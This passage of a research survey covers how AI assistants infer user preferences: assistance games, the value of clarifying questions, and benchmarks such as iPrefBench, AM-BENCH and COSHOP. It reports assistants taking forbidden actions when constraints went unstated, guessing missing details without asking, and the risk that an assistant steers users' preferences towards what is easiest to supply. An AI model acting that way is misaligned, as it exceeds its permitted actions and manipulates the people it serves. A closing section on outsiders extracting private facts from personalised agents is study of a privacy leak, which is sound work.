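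Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated demonstrations on a grid with 500 different rewards. In one example, an expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator trying to teach also visited the other good area. Across the simulations, robots that learned from teachers had significantly lower regret than robots that learned from experts. But the simulated teachers knew how the robot would interpret them, which few real users do.

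What an act reveals therefore depends on the human's whole policy, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out. Two staples show that θ is below 0.45 if the human is teaching, but only that it is below 0.5 if the human is ignoring the robot.

Assistance games are hard to solve for realistic tasks. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) presented a much faster method that also allows for human mistakes. *AssistanceZero* (2025) identifies two remaining obstacles. The assistant must plan without knowing exactly what the user wants, which is intractable in general, and it needs a model of how the user will respond. If that model is wrong about how rational the user is, the assistant may badly misread what they want.

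*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the game to language models, with the user's possible intents written in plain language. The simulated users differ from the assistant's model of the user to make the test more realistic.

### What a question is worth

Suppose an assistant is 80 per cent sure which of two things its user wants. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20. Asking the user loses 2 points for the time and irritation, and the user always answers truthfully.

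$$\text{act: } 0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4 \qquad\qquad \text{ask: } 10 - 2 = 8$$

The assistant should ask. Acting at once becomes the better choice only when its confidence exceeds about 93 per cent. In general, if a right guess gains $G$, a wrong one loses $L$ and a question costs $c$, an assistant with confidence $p$ should act without asking only if

$$1 - p < \frac{c}{G + L}.$$

The confidence an assistant needs before acting depends heavily on how bad a mistake would be. It can act at 83 per cent confidence if a wrong guess is easy to undo and loses only 2, but it needs 99 per cent if a wrong guess loses 200.

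The assistant's confidence also has to be accurate. If it is right 80 per cent of the time but believes it is right 95 per cent of the time, it will act, and will average 4 instead of 8.

The assistant could also wait for the user's next action. Suppose that action will point to the right option with probability 0.88, as the patron's first crate did. If it supports the assistant's guess, the assistant's confidence rises to 97 per cent and it can act. If it points the other way, the assistant asks. This plan is worth 8.7 on average before subtracting the loss from the delay, so waiting is better than asking at once if that loss is less than about 0.7.

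Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the value of asking question $a$ after a conversation $h$ as

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

where $o$ is the user's answer and $y$ is what the assistant then produces. The first term is the best result the assistant can expect once it has the answer, and the second is the best it can expect now. In the example, the difference is 10 − 4 = 6, which is well worth the cost of 2.

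A question is useful only if some answer would change what the assistant does. For example, if someone asks for a picture of a family at breakfast, the assistant could ask what wood the table is made of. The answer matters if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, but probably not otherwise.

### Goals hidden in a plan

Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models can recover unstated goals from a user's plan. They generated 500 problems in five standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks and operating planetary rovers. In each problem, a simulated user had two to six goals and left at least one out of the instructions. The model received the instructions and the plan the user expected the robot to follow, which was based on a few false beliefs about the starting situation. It had to name all the user's goals.

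A plan is useful evidence of what the user wants because some steps make sense only for a particular goal. A rover that calibrates its camera for a target probably needs to photograph it. But plans also have side effects, so a block may end up on the table because the user wants it there or because it was in the way.

The models were fairly small open ones, and none asked a question unprompted, although the instructions called for an immediate answer. The researchers then repeated the test, telling the models to ask questions and having another language model that knew the goals answer them. The table shows how often two of the models named every goal and nothing else.

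| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking helped Gemma a great deal in Blocksworld and made little difference elsewhere. Qwen did worse after asking in four of the five domains, though only by a point in Satellite. It added unwanted goals to 11 per cent of its answers before asking and to 36 per cent afterwards.

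This was partly because the model that played the user sometimes gave misleading information and at other times listed the goals outright, which left nothing to infer. The formula overestimates the value of a question if the user answers badly or the assistant misunderstands the answer.

### What the history can't settle

An assistant that knows nothing about its user can only guess what most people would want, but a record of the user's past choices lets it do better. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave phone assistants the history of an invented user, Jordan Avery, with 3,051 events such as restaurant bookings and workouts. They then gave the assistants 130 tasks with details missing. If Jordan asks for a table at "my usual restaurant", for example, the history shows which restaurant that is, but only Jordan knows the time and the number of guests. A simulated Jordan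 answered the assistants' questions but did not volunteer information.

The table shows results for four of the seven models, with one of them tested twice.

| Model | Tasks with every requirement met | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Ask-only details it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% |
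| Claude Sonnet 5, told to clarify first | 53.8% | 73.9% | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% |

Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6 per cent of the required operations, so it could work the phone well enough, but it more often failed to find out what Jordan wanted. Some models noticed a missing detail and guessed it, while others didn't notice and, for example, booked a trip on whatever dates the app had already filled in. *AssistanceZero* suggests that assistants ask so little partly because developers train them to produce single replies that people rate highly.

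Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to clarify first raised its success rate by 14.6 percentage points, but it sent Jordan 1.37 messages per task instead of 0.24, and more than half of its questions were unnecessary. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, each message lowers the score by 2 points and a failure scores 30 points less than a success. The extra messages then subtract 2.3 points per task, and the extra successes add 4.4. The instruction is therefore better overall, despite the unnecessary questions, unless Jordan minds each message almost twice as much as assumed here.

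More history helped Qwen3.8-27B infer unstated details, but it did not help the model ask about those it couldn't infer. Its score on inferable details rose from 35 per cent with no events to 63 per cent with the 50 most relevant ones, and adding the rest of the history brought no further gain. The share of ask-only details it asked about fell from 34 to 21 per cent as the history grew. In its reasoning, the model often considered asking Jordan, but then justified a guess or read too much into past behaviour.

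Models also personalised less well when Jordan had recently changed a habit, such as switching from window seats to aisle seats. They asked 2.3 times as many questions when Jordan's preferred option was unavailable, but often did not ask when a detail was merely missing.

These results all come from tests with one invented person, Jordan. Claude Sonnet 5 both played Jordan and scored the runs. Human judges agreed with its scoring of whether the task succeeded in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

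### Asking before patience runs out

Real users eventually stop answering questions, so an assistant should ask its most valuable ones early. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to do this for image generation. They took detailed descriptions of photographs and hid between one and 15 details from each. A simulated user who knew the full description answered the model's questions, and the model was rewarded for the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description.

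The untrained model recovered 27.7 per cent of the hidden details when it could ask one question per detail, and the trained model recovered 78.2 per cent. Without questions, they recovered 14.8 and 13.6 per cent respectively, so the training had improved the model's questions but not its guesses.

Some simulated users were impatient and might stop at any point, with the chance rising as the conversation went on. The trained model still recovered 69.1 per cent of the details from them. A version trained on impatient users recovered slightly less, 65.9 per cent, so that training gave no clear benefit. When the models could choose how many questions to ask, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

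The researchers then tested the model on 76 people over 456 rounds. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15.

| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

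With the trained assistant, people got closer to the photograph with fewer questions and in less time, but they read and wrote more. Its questions were long and invited full answers. The gains in similarity over the untrained assistant were small in absolute terms but statistically significant. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped sooner because they felt they had already said what mattered. If so, how long people were willing to continue depended partly on the questions they were asked.

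### Gaps that don't stop the work

A user can leave out the goal, the context needed to reach it, or the constraints on how to reach it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these omissions in *AM-BENCH*, using 48 computer tasks such as setting folder permissions or writing a report from access logs. They wrote a complete version of each task and six others in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. They tested five models in each of four *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools, and ran every combination three times, for 20,160 runs in total.

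| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the instructions left out the constraints, the assistants finished the task as often as they did with full instructions, but every completed run broke an unstated rule. This is a harsh test, because the researchers had deliberately supplied tools that led to forbidden actions, and an assistant can't follow a rule it has no way of knowing. The office tests described earlier, in which unauthorised changes were much rarer, may be closer to ordinary use.

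An assistant with no goal can't get far without asking for one. But nothing in the work reveals a missing constraint, as with the vase that Alice forgot to mention. If an assistant considers only one reading of its instructions, it gives that reading a probability of 1, and the formula then puts the value of asking at zero.

The researchers didn't reply to the assistants' questions, but estimated how often the assistants would have succeeded if every request for clarification had brought complete instructions. Success would have risen by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 points when the constraints were missing. These figures imply that the assistants asked in roughly 30 per cent of runs without a goal and 4 per cent of runs without constraints.

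How often assistants asked for clarification also depended on the harness. Across the incomplete versions, they asked in an average of 26.6 per cent of runs in one harness, compared with averages of 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three.

### When the user has no answer yet

The people who described photographs had the right answer in front of them, but a first-time buyer of hiking boots may have no opinion about tread depth because they don't know that it matters. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that users construct such preferences during the conversation rather than arriving with them.

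Saracay and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of features. Shoppers can state a preference about *search features*, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples before they can state one about *experience features*, such as style, and they need an explanation before they can state one about *credence features*, such as the difference between two fabrics.

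The researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All of them asked for help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after reading an explanation.

In the earlier example, asking a user who can only reply "I don't know" lowers the assistant's expected result from 4 to 2. An explanation that subtracts 4 from the result but leads to an answer three times in four gives an expected result of 4.5, slightly more than acting at once.

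The same researchers built a shopping test, COSHOP, in which 300 simulated users chose clothes, films or books. Each user had a target item, taken from a real person's record, but at first knew only a few of the features that mattered. The assistant had five turns of conversation before it recommended five items. It succeeded if the user picked the target.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time when it was given the full list of preferences, but only 27.6 per cent when it had to learn them through conversation. None of the five models exceeded 56 per cent in any of the three catalogues. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0 per cent when simulated users could answer every question and 27.7 per cent when the users needed examples and explanations for some features. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but none volunteered technical explanations. In a fifth of its questions,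 GPT-5.2 asked users to confirm something they had already said.

Replacing GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of its examples with complete ones raised its average success from 36 to 46 per cent. Some of the models in the test are now old, but the problem doesn't depend on a particular model, since no assistant can get an answer from a user who doesn't have one.

COSHOP is good evidence that clarifying questions alone can't serve users who know little about what they are choosing. It is much weaker evidence that these users have no settled preference to infer, because each simulated user starts with a target that never changes. The user only becomes aware of more of the target's features, which is closer to discovering a preference than to forming one.

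The sweater study leaves the same question open. A person who says they like a neckline after seeing three examples may have discovered a lasting taste or may have picked the best of the three. Telling these apart would require showing different people different examples and checking whether their preferences then differed.

If the examples do shape the preference, the assistance game no longer applies, because it assumes the user's reward stays fixed while the assistant learns about it. An assistant rewarded for the user's eventual satisfaction could then earn a high reward by steering the user towards whatever is easiest to supply.

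### What an assistant's choices reveal about its user

An assistant that has learned its user's preferences also acts on them when it deals with other people. Restaurant staff or a colleague may then know the user only through the assistant, and can infer things about the user from its choices.

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an outsider could learn in this way without access to the assistant's memory or the user's account. The outsider could make only ordinary requests and could not ask what the assistant knew. The outsider recovered everyday but personal facts, such as an interest in travel photography or a habit of visiting aquariums to concentrate.

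The researchers scored their method by F1, which combines the share of its claims that were correct with the share of the stored facts that it found, and has a maximum of 1. Across nearly 49,000 tests with three memory systems, the method scored 0.619, while the best earlier methods scored 0.100. It was worse at predicting what the assistant would choose in other tasks, scoring 0.289 out of 1.

The method scored 0.500 on three commercial memory services, from Google, Amazon and Mem0, while the best alternative scored 0.180. Half of the method's claims were correct, and it found half of the facts. The sample was small, with 20 facts per service, all about invented users. The researchers also included only facts they had confirmed the service kept, so the score doesn't show how much an outsider could learn about a typical customer.

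A single choice by an assistant is usually weak evidence of its user's preferences, because it may reflect the request or the assistant's habits. Suppose an assistant recommends a vegetarian restaurant nine times in ten for a vegetarian user and one time in ten for anyone else. If 5 per cent of users are vegetarian, one such recommendation raises the probability that this user is vegetarian to 32 per cent. A second, independent recommendation raises it to 81 per cent.

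A second recommendation adds no evidence about the user's diet if it comes from the same mistaken record as the first. Li and colleagues scored their method against what the system had stored about the user, so a high score means that an outsider can learn what is stored, whether or not it is true.

An assistant can reveal private information about a user even when the user's records are hidden. Some developers replace a user's history with a compressed profile, partly because outsiders then can't extract the original text. But the assistant's choices still depend on the profile and can reveal its contents, even when the user takes no part in the exchange.

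Li and colleagues tested three defences. The most effective cut the average score from roughly 0.5 to 0.187, but it also made the assistants less useful. A personalised choice is helpful because it depends on who the user is, which is also why it reveals something about them. None of the tested settings stopped the leak without making the assistants less useful.
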